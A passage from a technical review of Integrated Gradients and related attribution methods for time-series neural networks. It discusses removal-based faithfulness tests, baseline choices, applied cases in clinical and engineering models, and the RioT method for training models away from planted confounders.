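F1 = A_top × (1 − A_bottom) / (A_top + 1 − A_bottom)

This formula lacks the usual factor of 2, so its maximum is 0.5, and a score of 0.2 is better than it looks.

Turbé and colleagues compared six attribution methods on three types of network. Their real datasets were FordA, a two-class industrial dataset, and heart recordings labelled for right bundle branch block, a conduction disorder. The table gives the area for removing the top-ranked time steps. DeepLiftShap combines the older method DeepLIFT with Shapley values.

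| Network and dataset | IG | Shapley value sampling | DeepLiftShap | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, FordA | 0.364 | 0.380 | 0.296 | 0.181 |
| LSTM, heart | 0.326 | 0.348 | 0.156 | 0.088 |
| Convolutional, FordA | 0.485 | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.214 |
| Convolutional, heart | 0.313 | 0.341 | 0.465 | 0.047 |
| Transformer, FordA | 0.438 | 0.650 | 0.330 | 0.248 |
| Transformer, heart | 0.581 | 0.619 | 0.539 | 0.156 |

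IG beat random ranking in all six cases, but Shapley value sampling, which needs far more computation, beat IG in all six. The gap was small except for the transformer on FordA, where IG scored 0.438 and Shapley value sampling scored 0.650. Shapley value sampling has an advantage in such tests because it switches whole readings to other values, much as the test does.

Turbé and colleagues also checked whether scores are proportional to the effect of replacing the readings. If they are, replacing a group of readings that has half of the total positive score should produce half of the effect. None of the six methods consistently produced proportional scores. Turbé and colleagues conclude that scores rank time steps but don't measure each step's share of the prediction.

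This mismatch doesn't mean that the IG scores are wrong. Even exact IG scores would fail this check on a model with strong interactions between readings because, as in the four-step example, a step's exact score can differ from the drop caused by removing it.

Noise training can't be used to test a network already in service, because the researcher has to train a new one. The corrupted test series also don't exactly match the training series. In training, the program replaces blocks at random, but in the test it replaces the readings that score highest, such as the peak of every heartbeat, so the network may have seen few gaps in that arrangement. The claim by Turbé and colleagues that none of the drop comes from a change in distribution is therefore too strong, although their procedure should reduce the problem considerably.

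### Differences between one series and the next

Average results can hide maps that fail on many individual series. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo, 2024), a follow-up to InterpretTime, gives an example from a synthetic dataset. Replacing the top 15 per cent of readings ranked by DeepSHAP, a method related to DeepLIFT, produced an average drop of 0.66, but two of the four series shown had large drops and two had almost none. The top-ranked readings clustered around the informative wave in the two series with large drops, and were scattered across the series in the other two.

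Wei and colleagues describe the distribution of drops with two statistics. Skewness is negative when most drops are high and a few are much lower. Excess kurtosis is high when most drops cluster tightly and a few are far away. They call a method robust if its drops have strongly negative skewness and high kurtosis.

Neither statistic depends on the average drop. If every drop were 0.5 smaller, both would stay the same, so a consistently poor method could look robust. KernelSHAP, the weakest method in Wei and colleagues' tests, got a high kurtosis in one experiment because most of its drops were close to zero. They therefore advise checking the average first and using these statistics only for methods with a high enough average drop.

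IG's results for LSTMs and transformers varied widely across 20 public datasets. Wei and colleagues conclude that IG found the important readings in some datasets and missed them in others. A good IG result on one dataset is weak evidence that IG will work on another. Shapley value sampling was the most reliable method for LSTMs and transformers, and DeepSHAP was the most reliable for convolutional networks.

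The drop in probability can also be small when the map is right. If the model is very confident, removing the time steps it relies on most may barely change the probability, whereas a series near the decision boundary can change class after a small alteration. Wei and colleagues tested this by calibrating a transformer during training, which brings its predicted probabilities closer to how often it is right. This improved the robustness scores but didn't change how the methods compared. Someone relying on a single patient's map could run the removal test on that patient's record and compare the drop with those from random removals in the same record.

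### When opposite contributions cancel

InterpretTime discards negative scores, so it doesn't test whether a map identifies evidence against the prediction. If a test includes that evidence, opposing contributions can cancel out. For example, if a class has a probability of 0.5 and two readings contribute +0.4 and −0.4 to it, removing both at once leaves the probability at 0.5, so the test shows no effect. Removing them one at a time changes the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 and back to 0.5, and these absolute changes sum to 0.8.

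A test that removes both readings at once can therefore give a worse ranking a higher score. If another method picks two readings that contribute +0.05 each, removing them changes the probability by 0.1, while removing the two strongest readings changes it by zero. Jang and colleagues argue that such tests have given higher scores to methods whose top-ranked readings all change the probability in the same direction.

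They propose two measures that add up the changes step by step. Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD) removes the K readings with the largest absolute scores, one after another. Writing p_c(k) for the probability of class c after k removals,

CPD = Σ_k Σ_c |p_c(k) − p_c(k+1)|, for k = 0, …, K − 1

Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP) uses the same formula but removes the time steps with the smallest absolute scores first. A good map has a high CPD and a low CPP. Both measures sum the changes over all classes, so with two classes every change counts twice. In the example above, the CPD is 1.6 because the other class's probability also moves by 0.4 at each step.

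### Results on intensive-care records

Jang and colleagues compared the old and new measures on MIMIC-III, a set of 22,988 intensive-care stays, using a recurrent network that predicts death in hospital. They ranked IG scores both by absolute size ("unsigned") and from most positive to most negative ("signed"). They then masked 10 per cent of the readings at once. The middle column gives the share of predictions that stayed the same, where lower is better.

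| Method | Predictions retained | CPD, K = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| IG, signed | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| IG, unsigned | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

Removing the time steps ranked highest by signed IG changed 14.5 per cent of the predictions, compared with only 2.6 per cent for unsigned IG, although both rankings use the same attribution map. The signed ranking puts readings that support the prediction first, so the effects of removing them add up. The unsigned ranking mixes in readings that oppose the prediction, and the effects cancel. Unsigned IG scores higher than signed IG on CPD, as expected from this cancelling.

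TIMING, which keeps random segments of the series fixed while IG varies the rest, had the highest CPD. Unsigned IG scored almost as high, far above the three methods designed for time series. The absolute effects were still modest. With two classes, CPD counts each change twice, so IG's 0.342 means the probability of death moved by a total of 0.171 on average as 50 of the record's 1,536 readings were removed.

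IG also outperformed the other methods with different networks. For a transformer, CPD was 0.103 for IG, 0.052 for Extrmask and 0.011 for ContraLSP. For a convolutional network, the figures were 0.925, 0.480 and 0.132.

When zeros replaced the removed values, TIMING's CPD was 109.8 per cent higher than IG's on Boiler, 34.8 per cent higher on Wafer and between 1 and 11.1 per cent higher on the other four datasets. Boiler contains data from simulated heating boilers, although Jang and colleagues list it among their real-world datasets. On Freezer, TIMING's CPD was 0.409 and IG's was 0.405, with standard errors of about 0.11, so this result is little evidence that TIMING is better.

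### Movement that CPD can't interpret

CPD depends on the order of removal in a way unrelated to how well a map measures importance. Suppose a model adds four contributions of +1, +1, −1 and −1, then limits the total to between 0 and 1, so its output starts at 0. The table shows the effect of removing the four readings in two different orders.

| Order of removal | Successive outputs | Total change |
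|---|---|---|
| −1, +1, −1, +1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 4 |
| −1, −1, +1, +1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 |

All four contributions have the same size, so neither order is a better ranking, yet alternating the signs doubles the score. This happens because the output is limited; without the limit, both totals would be 4. Class probabilities are limited too. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating signs can inflate CPD and say that methods shouldn't use the signs to arrange the order. That prevents deliberate inflation, but the signs can still alternate by chance in a ranking by absolute size.

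The convolutional network's results suggest that many predictions do move back and forth. With K = 100, IG's CPD was 1.349, so the probability of death moved by a total of 0.67 on average. If every prediction had moved steadily in one direction, at least a third of them would have changed class. But when Jang and colleagues masked 20 per cent of the readings at once, about 300 per record, only 9.5 per cent of predictions changed class, probably because much of the movement had reversed.

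That reversal could come from evidence for and against death, which is what Jang and colleagues want CPD to capture. It could also come from a network responding erratically to unfamiliar inputs. Replacing one reading in a smooth recording with zero creates a sudden spike, and replacing its neighbour may remove it. CPD adds up both changes, so it depends on the model's response to every series along the way, whereas a test that removes everything at once depends on the response to a single altered series. Training the network with noise, as InterpretTime does, would make an erratic response less likely, but the CPD experiments follow the usual practice of testing a network trained without it.

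### The choice of replacement value

The main MIMIC-III tests replaced removed readings with zero and also used zero as IG's baseline. Mercier and colleagues did the same. This gives IG an advantage, because its scores describe the change from zero to the actual reading, and the test reverses that change.

For example, suppose a model adds two channels, whose readings are 5 and 1. With a zero baseline, IG gives them scores of 5 and 1, and setting each to zero lowers the output by the same amounts. But suppose the test instead replaces each reading with its channel's average, and the averages are 4 and −2. Replacing the first reading then lowers the output by 1 and replacing the second lowers it by 3, so IG's ranking is wrong for this test. The ranking would be correct if IG's baseline were also (4, −2).

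Jang and colleagues repeated their tests, this time masking 10 per cent of the readings cumulatively and replacing them with average values. The table gives the CPD for IG, TIMING and Gradient SHAP, which is closely related to IG.

| Dataset | IG, average | Gradient SHAP, average | TIMING, average | IG, zero | Gradient SHAP, zero | TIMING, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 0.243 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.549 | 0.522 | 0.597 |
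| PAM (activity sensors) | 0.448 | 0.421 | 0.463 | 0.573 | 0.518 | 0.602 |
| Boiler | 0.759 | 0.752 | 1.259 | 0.752 | 0.747 | 1.578 |
| Epilepsy | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Wafer | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.674 | 0.500 | 0.485 | 0.674 |
| Freezer | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.409 | 0.405 | 0.397 | 0.409 |

On MIMIC-III, replacing removed values with the average instead of zero cut IG's CPD by more than half and put it just below Gradient SHAP. The two are effectively tied, since the difference (0.007) is smaller than the standard error (0.015). IG still scored well above Extrmask (0.154) and ContraLSP (0.048). Using zero as both IG's baseline and the replacement value therefore helps explain the size of IG's score, but not its lead over these two methods. Wafer and Freezer can't be used to check this because both replacements gave the same results to three decimal places.

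TIMING's improvement over IG on MIMIC-III also depends on what replaces the removed values. With K = 50, TIMING's CPD was 0.366 and IG's was 0.342 when the replacements were zeros, but 0.177 and 0.172 when they were averages.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) examines the same issue for SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values. SHAP needs a "background" to stand in for missing readings, much as IG needs a baseline. The paper compares two backgrounds, all zeros and the average training series, on five datasets and four classifiers, and scores the maps with two kinds of removal test.

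One test was InterpretTime, with four kinds of replacement, including random noise and averages. The other, AUC Difference, deletes the top-ranked readings from the original series by replacing them with those of an average series from another class. It then starts from that average series and inserts the original readings in the same order. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve.

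In most combinations of dataset and classifier, the background and the replacement made little difference. In some, however, changing the evaluation method or the replacement reversed which background scored best. For the MiniRocket classifier on GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, the average background scored best under AUC Difference and the zero background scored best under InterpretTime. On recordings of a weightlifting exercise, the best background under InterpretTime changed with the replacement. For a convolutional network on the light curves of stars, the zero background scored best when readings were replaced with the overall mean, and the average background scored best when they were replaced with local means.

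On GunPoint, accuracy under InterpretTime fell slightly and then rose as more readings were removed. Removing information shouldn't normally improve accuracy, so the classifier was probably responding to the replacement values. Papadeas and colleagues left out InterpretTime's noise training because it made the non-neural classifiers less accurate, and they suspect that leaving it out caused the inconsistent rankings.

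Their study didn't include IG, but it shows that changing the replacement can reverse the ranking of two otherwise identical methods. Differences as small as the one between IG and Gradient SHAP are therefore weak evidence unless they hold under several replacements. IG's lead over ContraLSP is better supported, since IG scored about five times as high even with average replacement.

### Why the best methods on synthetic maps score lower here

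ContraLSP and Extrmask recover the planted points in Switch-Feature better than IG does, but they don't beat IG on CPD on either Switch-Feature or MIMIC-III. This may be partly because the network hardly uses some of the planted points.

A trained mask tends to push scores towards 0 or 1, which can raise AUR but doesn't help with CPD. CPD with K = 50 depends on which 50 of the 1,536 readings score highest, so if a mask gives several hundred readings nearly the same high score, the choice of 50 is close to arbitrary. Mercier and colleagues give a similar explanation for why Dynamask, another mask method, did poorly in their agreement test.

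Jang and colleagues add that mask methods tend to give zero importance to readings that count against the prediction. These readings then rank lowest, and removing them changes the prediction and raises CPP. Extrmask also learns its own replacement values while training the mask, so the readings it selects may matter most when those values fill the gaps, rather than the zeros or averages that the test inserts.

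The mask methods do better when the test removes many readings at once. With 20 per cent of the readings masked, the recurrent network's confidence fell by an average of 0.234 for Extrmask and 0.127 for ContraLSP, but only 0.001 for unsigned IG. On the convolutional network, masking the readings ContraLSP selected changed 41.7 per cent of the predictions, compared with 9.5 per cent for unsigned IG. On the recurrent network, ContraLSP changed fewer predictions than unsigned IG at 10 per cent masking but more at 20 per cent.

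CPD is suited to ranking single readings by their effect in either direction. Testing whether a group of readings together produced the predicted class requires removing the whole group at once. Unsigned IG is a poor choice for finding such a group because it mixes supporting and opposing evidence. Signed IG is a better candidate. It changed more predictions than any other method in the 10 per cent test, but Jang and colleagues don't report its results for the convolutional network, where ContraLSP did best.

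## What happened when it was used on applied models

Researchers who use IG usually have one trained model and want to know what it relies on. They compute a map, then look for a way to check it. In the applications below, the checks range from looking at two patients' maps to running the model with part of the signal missing.

### One map for every prediction

In *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, Yadav and Subbian (2025) applied IG and 13 other methods to a small transformer that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care. Every five minutes, the model estimates whether failure will occur within the next 12 hours. It reads 231 clinical variables over 2,016 time steps, or seven days, and a mask stops each prediction from using later readings.

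IG explains one output at a time, so each prediction has its own map of 2,016 × 231 = 465,696 scores. The 2,016 predictions for one patient produce about 939 million scores per class. Readings taken after a prediction can't affect it and must score zero, which leaves about 470 million scores that can be nonzero.

Yadav and Subbian chose two patients who had complete seven-day records and more than one period of failure. For each patient, they compared the maps for two predictions made five minutes apart. The maps differed sharply, although Yadav and Subbian expected a patient's condition to change little in that time. Nearly all the credit went to readings at the current step rather than earlier ones. They don't state which baseline they used, but they ran IG with the Captum software, which uses zeros by default.

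They consider these maps failures because the maps don't show the gradual changes that lead up to an emergency, and there is no obvious way to combine thousands of them into one. They recommend learned masks instead, such as Dynamask and Extremal Mask, which produce a single map for the whole stay and can include a penalty on abrupt changes over time. On the same two patients, the mask scores varied more smoothly and rose as the failure approached.

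However, the sparse IG maps could be faithful. Yadav and Subbian define circulatory failure by lactate level, blood pressure and medication, so the model may rely mostly on their latest values. Neighbouring maps would then differ sharply even if the model treated both steps the same way, because the map for step 199 would put its credit on step 199 and the map for step 200 would put it on step 200. Aligning the maps by the age of each reading would show whether anything else had changed.

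Sequential IG, which replaces one time step and keeps all the others, also assigned most of the attribution to the current step. This is consistent with a model that relies on the newest readings, but it would also happen if the earlier readings were redundant.

The earlier readings may also matter more than they appear to in the heatmaps, because many faint scores can add up to a large total. Reporting what share of the credit goes to readings of each age would show whether this happens.

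A penalty on abrupt changes produces smooth maps whatever the model does, so the smoother mask maps are not evidence that masks are more faithful. A mask score also covers a reading's effect on all the predictions in the stay, while each IG map covers one prediction. A mask could therefore highlight the hours before the failure even if every prediction depended only on its own current readings, because each hour's readings would still affect that hour's prediction.

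Because IG is linear, running it once on the sum of a period's predictions also produces one map for the whole period. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* runs IG on the sum of the model's raw scores over the time steps that a catalogue labels as part of an event.

A direct test for the intensive-care model would keep a patient's latest readings, replace the earlier ones with another patient's, and measure how much the prediction changes. Yadav and Subbian report no such test; they inspected the maps by eye for only two patients. It is also unclear whether those patients were already in circulatory failure at the chosen steps or only at high risk of it. If they were already in failure, the predictions fall outside the model's task, and the maps may be of little use for understanding its normal behaviour.

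### A patient with median test results

An early use of IG on hospital records shows how a sensible baseline can hide part of what a model uses. In *Modelling EHR timeseries by restricting feature interaction*, Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2019) predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. Their model is a recurrent network that processes each of 100 variables separately and combines them only at the end. For each variable in each time window, the model receives a value, interpolated if missing, and an indicator of whether staff measured the variable in that window.

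Their baseline is a patient with the same measurements taken at the same times, but with every result equal to the population median. They used 50 path points.

Zhang and colleagues show the maps for one patient, who had poor neurological function throughout and rising sodium and blood pH. The attributions matched what clinicians would expect. They also changed more smoothly than those of a standard recurrent network, which jumped even when the readings barely moved. Zhang and colleagues think the standard network was too sensitive to brief combinations of values. They selected the four measurements where the two models' attributions differed most, so the example shows how large the difference can be rather than its typical size.

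The median-patient baseline suits a doctor who wants to know which results were alarming, but it hides any information in the timing of the tests. Doctors order tests at their discretion, so an extra blood test at 3 a.m. may mean that someone was worried. The indicator for that test has the same value in the baseline and in the real record, so its IG attribution is zero.

Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the predicted risk of death whenever staff order a lactate test at night, whatever the result. If the baseline patient had the same test, the 0.3 is in both outputs and cancels when IG subtracts one from the other, and the completeness check does not detect this.

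Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of their model without the indicators. Its AU-ROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, was 0.8576, compared with 0.8665 for the original. The standard deviation across runs was 0.0020, so the indicators probably helped slightly. The area under the precision-recall curve barely changed. As with ROAR, retraining shows that the indicators contain useful information but doesn't measure how heavily the original model relied on them.

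A second baseline, with no tests at all, would separate the two effects:

F(patient) − F(no tests) = [F(patient) − F(same tests, median results)] + [F(same tests, median results) − F(no tests)]

Zhang and colleagues' map divides up only the first bracket. The second bracket is the effect of having had those tests at those times, which takes two model calls to compute. The weakness of this calculation is that an intensive-care patient with no tests for 48 hours is out-of-distribution.

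Testing patterns are likely to contain confounders, because they reflect a hospital's habits as well as the patient's condition. The same is true of the monitors' alarm limits, such as the heart rate at which an alarm sounds, which make up 18 of the model's 100 variables. With the median-patient baseline, Integrated Gradients attributes importance to an unusual alarm limit, but not to the fact that staff recorded one.

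### Removing one property of the signal

Researchers can also choose a baseline that removes one property of a series. In *Towards Interpretable Damage Detection Based on Aerodynamic Pressure Measurements*, Franz, Duthé and colleagues (2026) did this with a model that detects structural damage. They mounted a section of wing on a vibrating beam in a wind tunnel and sawed progressively deeper cuts into the beam. They trained separate convolutional networks for wing angles of 0° and 8° to the wind. Each network used 1.5-second series (150 time steps) from 37 pressure sensors on the wing to distinguish six conditions: an undamaged beam, four depths of cut, and an undamaged beam with added weight.

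They used three baselines, with 200 path points for each map:

- zeros throughout, intended to represent air pressure without wind or vibration
- the original series with each sensor's mean subtracted, so only the fluctuations remain
- each sensor's mean held constant, so the fluctuations disappear

The map gives credit only to what the baseline lacks. The second baseline lacks the means, so the map credits only those, just as it credited only the hum when the baseline was the recording with its 50 Hz hum filtered out. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says that an explicit baseline "states the question being asked". For weather and climate models, it suggests baselines such as the average conditions for that day of the year or a reference forecast.

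With all three baselines, the sensors near the front edge of the wing received the most credit. With the first two, the scores at 0° came in bursts that followed the vibration, while those at 8° hardly changed over time. Franz and colleagues concluded that the 0° network recognises recurring patterns and that the 8° network relies mainly on constant features of the signal.

They then gave the baselines to the trained networks as inputs, to check the maps without using gradients. They also trained new networks on the reduced data. The table gives the average accuracy on test data, where guessing would score 16.7 per cent.

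| Input | Original network, 0° | Original network, 8° | New network, 0° | New network, 8° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full signal | 91.6% | 89.2% | – | – |
| Zeros | 16.7% | 16.7% | – | – |
| Fluctuations only | 16.7% | 16.7% | 47.4% | 34.8% |
| Means only | 50.4% | 62.0% | 86.5% | 83.7% |

Removing the fluctuations lowered the 0° network's performance by 41 percentage points and the 8° network's by 27. The result agrees with the maps, which suggested that the 0° network relied more on changes over time. This test is the best support for an IG map in these applications because it was run on the same networks that the maps explain.

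Franz and colleagues conclude that differences in mean pressure between sensors are the main source of information and that fluctuations are secondary. The results from the new networks support this as a conclusion about the data. The original networks' loss of 41 points is large but harder to interpret, because these networks had never received perfectly constant signals and some of the loss may come from the unfamiliar inputs.

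Small total scores with the means-only baseline are also weaker evidence than they seem. Franz and colleagues add up each sensor's scores and take the small totals as a hint that fluctuations matter little. But a sensor's deviations from its own mean always add up to zero, so if the slope is constant over the window, the sensor's scores also add up to zero, even if the individual scores are large.

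One of the front sensors had large negative scores that Franz and colleagues couldn't explain physically, while two of its neighbours had mostly positive ones. A network that responds to the pressure difference between neighbouring sensors could produce this pattern. They don't report removing the front sensors or swapping their signals, either of which would test both this explanation and the claim that the network relies most on those sensors.

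Franz and colleagues warn that IG shows how the model's output responds to changes in the input and doesn't provide a causal or physically unique explanation. For example, a deeper cut lets the beam sag and twist further, which probably changes the mean pressure on the wing. But a saw cut can't be undone, so recordings with deeper cuts must have come later. If the sensors drifted during the experiment and the preprocessing didn't fully correct for it, the means would also differ between cut depths because of the drift. IG would attribute importance to the means in either case. Franz and colleagues leave open how much of the pressure shift comes from the beam's deformation.

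### Plausible maps and faithful maps

A map is plausible if it matches what an expert would look for, and faithful if it matches what the model uses. Expert agreement tests plausibility. It is evidence of faithfulness only if there is another reason to believe the model works the way the expert does.

The solar-wind study systematically compares its IG map with expert knowledge. The model detects regions where fast solar wind runs into slower wind, using 11 variables over six days. The baseline is the average of each series' first 20 hours, which represents quiet wind before the event. Most of the attribution fell between steps 350 and 500 of 864. Density and magnetic field strength received the largest shares (24.3 and 21.6 per cent), and two measures of sideways flow together received 13.6 per cent.

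To check this, the researchers averaged the measurements from 676 events without using the model. The averages showed the same changes in density and magnetic field, and a smaller but consistent sideways deflection. *Finding Novel Precursors for Solar Wind Stream Interaction Regions* presents the agreement as strong evidence that the model learned real physical properties.

The agreement shows that the map is physically plausible, but some of the agreement comes from the method itself. Every series has its event in the middle, and the explained output covers only the steps labelled as the event. IG also multiplies each slope by the distance from quiet wind, which favours variables that change during an event. To test whether the model needs the sideways flow, one could replace it with its quiet-wind values and measure how much worse detection gets.

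Heart recordings allow a more precise comparison, because medical guidelines specify which part of the heartbeat to examine for each condition. Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Inspection*, trained four convolutional networks, one per heart condition, and explained their correct positive diagnoses with 13 methods. Two cardiologists marked the relevant part of the heartbeat. The table gives the percentage of positive credit that fell there. For reference, the recording itself is also used as a map, so a higher voltage gets a higher score.

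| Condition | Relevant part of the heartbeat | IG | Recording itself | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrioventricular block | Interval before the main spike | 28.1% | 12.2% | 34.0% |
| Ischaemia | Flat segment after the spike | 29.0% | 35.1% | 38.1% |
| Right bundle branch block | The spike and its shape | 96.2% | 60.7% | 31.9% |
| Left bundle branch block | The spike and its shape | 80.6% | 46.5% | 31.9% |

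IG did well when the relevant part was the tall spike and worse than chance when it was a low or flat stretch. The size of its scores followed the size of the readings more closely than any other method's did, with an average rank correlation of 0.69. Gumpfer and colleagues attribute this to multiplying by the distance from the baseline. But IG's scores were more concentrated on the relevant part than the readings themselves were in three of the four conditions, so the gradients seem to add something beyond size.

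Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test faithfulness. They argue against IG and similar methods because different methods gave very different maps for the same networks. For ischaemia, one version of LRP put 4.6 per cent of its credit on the flat segment, while a modified version that uses only the sign of each reading put 63.8 per cent there. They argue that the two versions can't both be tracking the model equally well.

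That argument shows that the choice of method matters, but not which map is right. The two versions' different scores for the flat segment could both be right, because one version scores what the actual voltage contributed and the other removes the effect of the voltage's size.

IG's attributions for atrioventricular block could also be faithful despite their low score. In this condition, the interval before the spike is too long. If the network measures that interval from the positions of the waves at either end, credit on the spike would be correct. Moving the spike slightly without changing its shape, and checking whether the diagnosis changes, would help settle this.

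*CardioLoom* (2026) presents an electrocardiogram model and uses IG with a baseline of zeros. It applies the completeness check, which tests only the integration and so addresses neither question. Like Gumpfer et al. and Franz et al., it explains only correct classifications, which makes confounders harder to find because they often show up in a model's errors.

Choosing the method with the most plausible maps can hide confounders too. If a heart model relied on electrical noise from one hospital's equipment, a faithful map would highlight the noise and score worse against the guideline than a map that wrongly highlighted the medically relevant segment. Gumpfer and colleagues acknowledge that if every method highlighted the same region outside the guideline, their test couldn't distinguish a shortcut in the model from a bias shared by the methods.

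## Experiments with known confounders

With an applied model, nobody knows in advance whether there is a confounder to find. Kraus and colleagues therefore planted confounders in the training data of seven public datasets. They also recorded a new dataset on a factory press, where the speed of the machine can give away the answer. Their aim was to correct the models, not to measure how often IG finds a confounder. Their method, Right on Time (RioT), has four steps:

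1. Select the training series to review, by default all of them.
2. Compute an IG map for each series, using a baseline of zeros.
3. Ask a person to mark the time steps that the model should ignore.
4. Train the model with a penalty on the attribution inside the marked area.

The penalty comes from earlier work on other kinds of data. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020) describes a version by Ross and colleagues that penalises the plain gradient at inputs a person considers irrelevant. It is mainly meant for models that give the right answer for the wrong reason, a problem that doesn't show up in an accuracy score if the test data contain the same confounder.

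### The penalty

The person's marks form a mask, a(t), which is 1 at the marked time steps and 0 elsewhere. Writing e(t) for the IG score at step t and N for the number of training series, the loss is

Loss = task error + λ × (1/N) × Σₓ Σₜ [a(t) · e(t)]²

λ weights the penalty relative to the task error. A series without marks adds nothing to the penalty. For a confounder in the frequency domain, the mask covers parts of the map's Fourier transform instead. A model can be trained with both penalties at once, each with its own λ.

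To reduce the penalty, the training program has to compute how the IG scores change with the network's weights. The scores depend on derivatives of the output with respect to the readings, so this calculation requires second derivatives. The program computes the product of the second-derivative matrix and a vector without constructing the full matrix. This is fast, although training still takes longer than usual.

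RioT's use of the absolute distance from the baseline makes no difference to the penalty on time steps. Writing g for the average slope,

(|x(t) − x′(t)| · g)² = ([x(t) − x′(t)] · g)²

In the four-step example, marking step 4 adds 4 to the penalty whether its score is 2 or −2, so the two versions train the same network.

Squaring doesn't help with readings that equal the baseline. Step 3 has a reading of 0 and a slope of 3, so marking it adds nothing to the penalty, while a penalty on the plain gradient would add 9. Because Kraus and colleagues standardise their data and use a zero baseline, their penalty can't discourage a model from using a confounder made of average readings, such as a sensor that sticks at its usual value.

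### Four planted confounders

The confounders for classification differ from those for forecasting:

| Task | Confounder in time | Confounder in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | A sine wave replaces a segment of the series, with a different frequency for each class | A sine wave runs through the whole series, with a different frequency for each class |
| Forecasting | Future values overwrite the start of the input | An impulse of fixed size recurs every k steps |

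The sine wave in class j is an amplitude times sin(t·(2 + j)π). As printed, t counts whole time steps, which makes the wave zero everywhere, so the program presumably rescales t. If t runs from 0 to 1 over the segment, class 0 gets one full cycle and class 1 gets one and a half.

Suppose a model reads steps 0 to 8 and has to forecast steps 9 to 11. The confounder replaces the values at steps 0 to 2 with the future values from steps 9 to 11, so the model can forecast by repeating its first three inputs. The copying happens in every second training window. Kraus and colleagues compare it to a transmission fault that duplicates data packets.

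The impulses work differently because they don't reveal the rest of the forecast. During training, they occur in both the input and the future values, so the model learns to predict them, but they are missing from the test data. A damaged roller beside a water pipe could cause such impulses by disturbing the flow sensor's readings at regular intervals.

All four confounders occur only in the training data, not in the validation or test data. No person reviewed the maps in these experiments, because the program generated the masks from the known positions or frequencies of the confounders.

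### Averaging maps over a forecast horizon

For a forecaster, RioT averages the maps for the W future steps, so that a person has only one map to review:

e(t) = (1/W) × Σᵢ eᵢ(t)

Suppose the forecast has two steps, and a past reading contributes +1 to one and −1 to the other. Its average score is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so marking the reading adds nothing to the penalty, even though it affects both steps. Squaring the scores before averaging would give (1 + 1)/2 = 1, but would require a separate IG calculation for each forecast step instead of one for the average forecast.

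This cancellation leaves a loophole for the copied future values. Let the copied readings be x₁ to x_W and let m be their mean. A model could forecast

Fᵢ = xᵢ − m + L

where L is an estimate of the average future level based only on the unmarked readings. The terms xᵢ − m sum to zero, so the average forecast is L. The copied readings therefore all score zero in the averaged map, and the penalty is zero. Yet the model has copied the entire shape of the future and estimated only its level. On clean data, it would wrongly repeat the shape of the oldest readings. There is no evidence that any of the trained models did this, but the penalty wouldn't have prevented it.

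### Accuracy on clean data

The table gives results for the fully convolutional network (FCN) with the sine segment. Kraus and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight, averaged over five training runs. "Revised" means trained with the penalty, and "unconfounded" means trained on the original data.

| Dataset | Confounded, training | Confounded, test | Revised, training | Revised, test | Unconfounded, training | Unconfounded, test |
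|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault Detection A | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| FordA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| FordB | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Sleep | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The confounded models clearly relied on the sine segment, since they scored perfectly in training and much worse without it. On Sleep, the confounded model did no better than always predicting the same class, which would score at least 0.11 because every dataset has fewer than ten classes.

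The penalty recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy on Fault Detection A and 85 per cent on Sleep, but less than half on FordB. When a sine wave ran through the whole series, the penalty raised accuracy on Sleep from 0.27 to 0.45, but on Fault Detection A the rise from 0.87 to 0.90 was no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

A model could score well on clean data, where the confounder is absent, and still follow the confounder whenever it is present. The training accuracies suggest that this happened on FordA and FordB. The revised models still got 99 per cent of the confounded training data right, compared with 92 and 93 per cent for the models trained without the confounder. The extra accuracy probably came from the sine segment. On Sleep, training accuracy fell from 100 to 60 per cent, below the unconfounded model's 68 per cent, so it gives no sign that the model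 was still using the segment. A direct test would add one class's sine segment to test series from another class and count how often the prediction changes.

The results also depend on the network. The accuracy of OFA, a larger model built on a pretrained language model, rose from 0.53 to 0.98 on Fault Detection A, matching its accuracy without the confounder. Its training accuracy on FordA fell to 0.92, the same as without the confounder.

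Some of the improvement was possible without any map. Early stopping ends training when validation performance stops improving. On Fault Detection A, this alone brought the FCN to 0.91, compared with 0.93 for RioT. It helped OFA much less, bringing it only to 0.67.

Both remedies benefited from clean validation data, which Kraus and colleagues also used to choose λ. Someone with such data could discover that the model has a problem by comparing its accuracy on training and validation data, without computing a map. The experiments don't show how well RioT would work if λ had to be chosen without clean validation data.

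Another remedy is to change the data instead of the loss. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, compared the two approaches on images of handwritten digits. Each training image had a grey square in one corner whose shade revealed the digit, while the squares in the test images had random shades. With neither remedy, the network classified 78.9 per cent of the test images correctly. Penalising the gradient in the square during training raised this to 98.8 per cent, and adding corrected examples to the training data instead raised it to 98.9 per cent. A similar comparison for time series would show whether the IG penalty works better than overwriting the marked readings with random values.

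### Errors in forecasting

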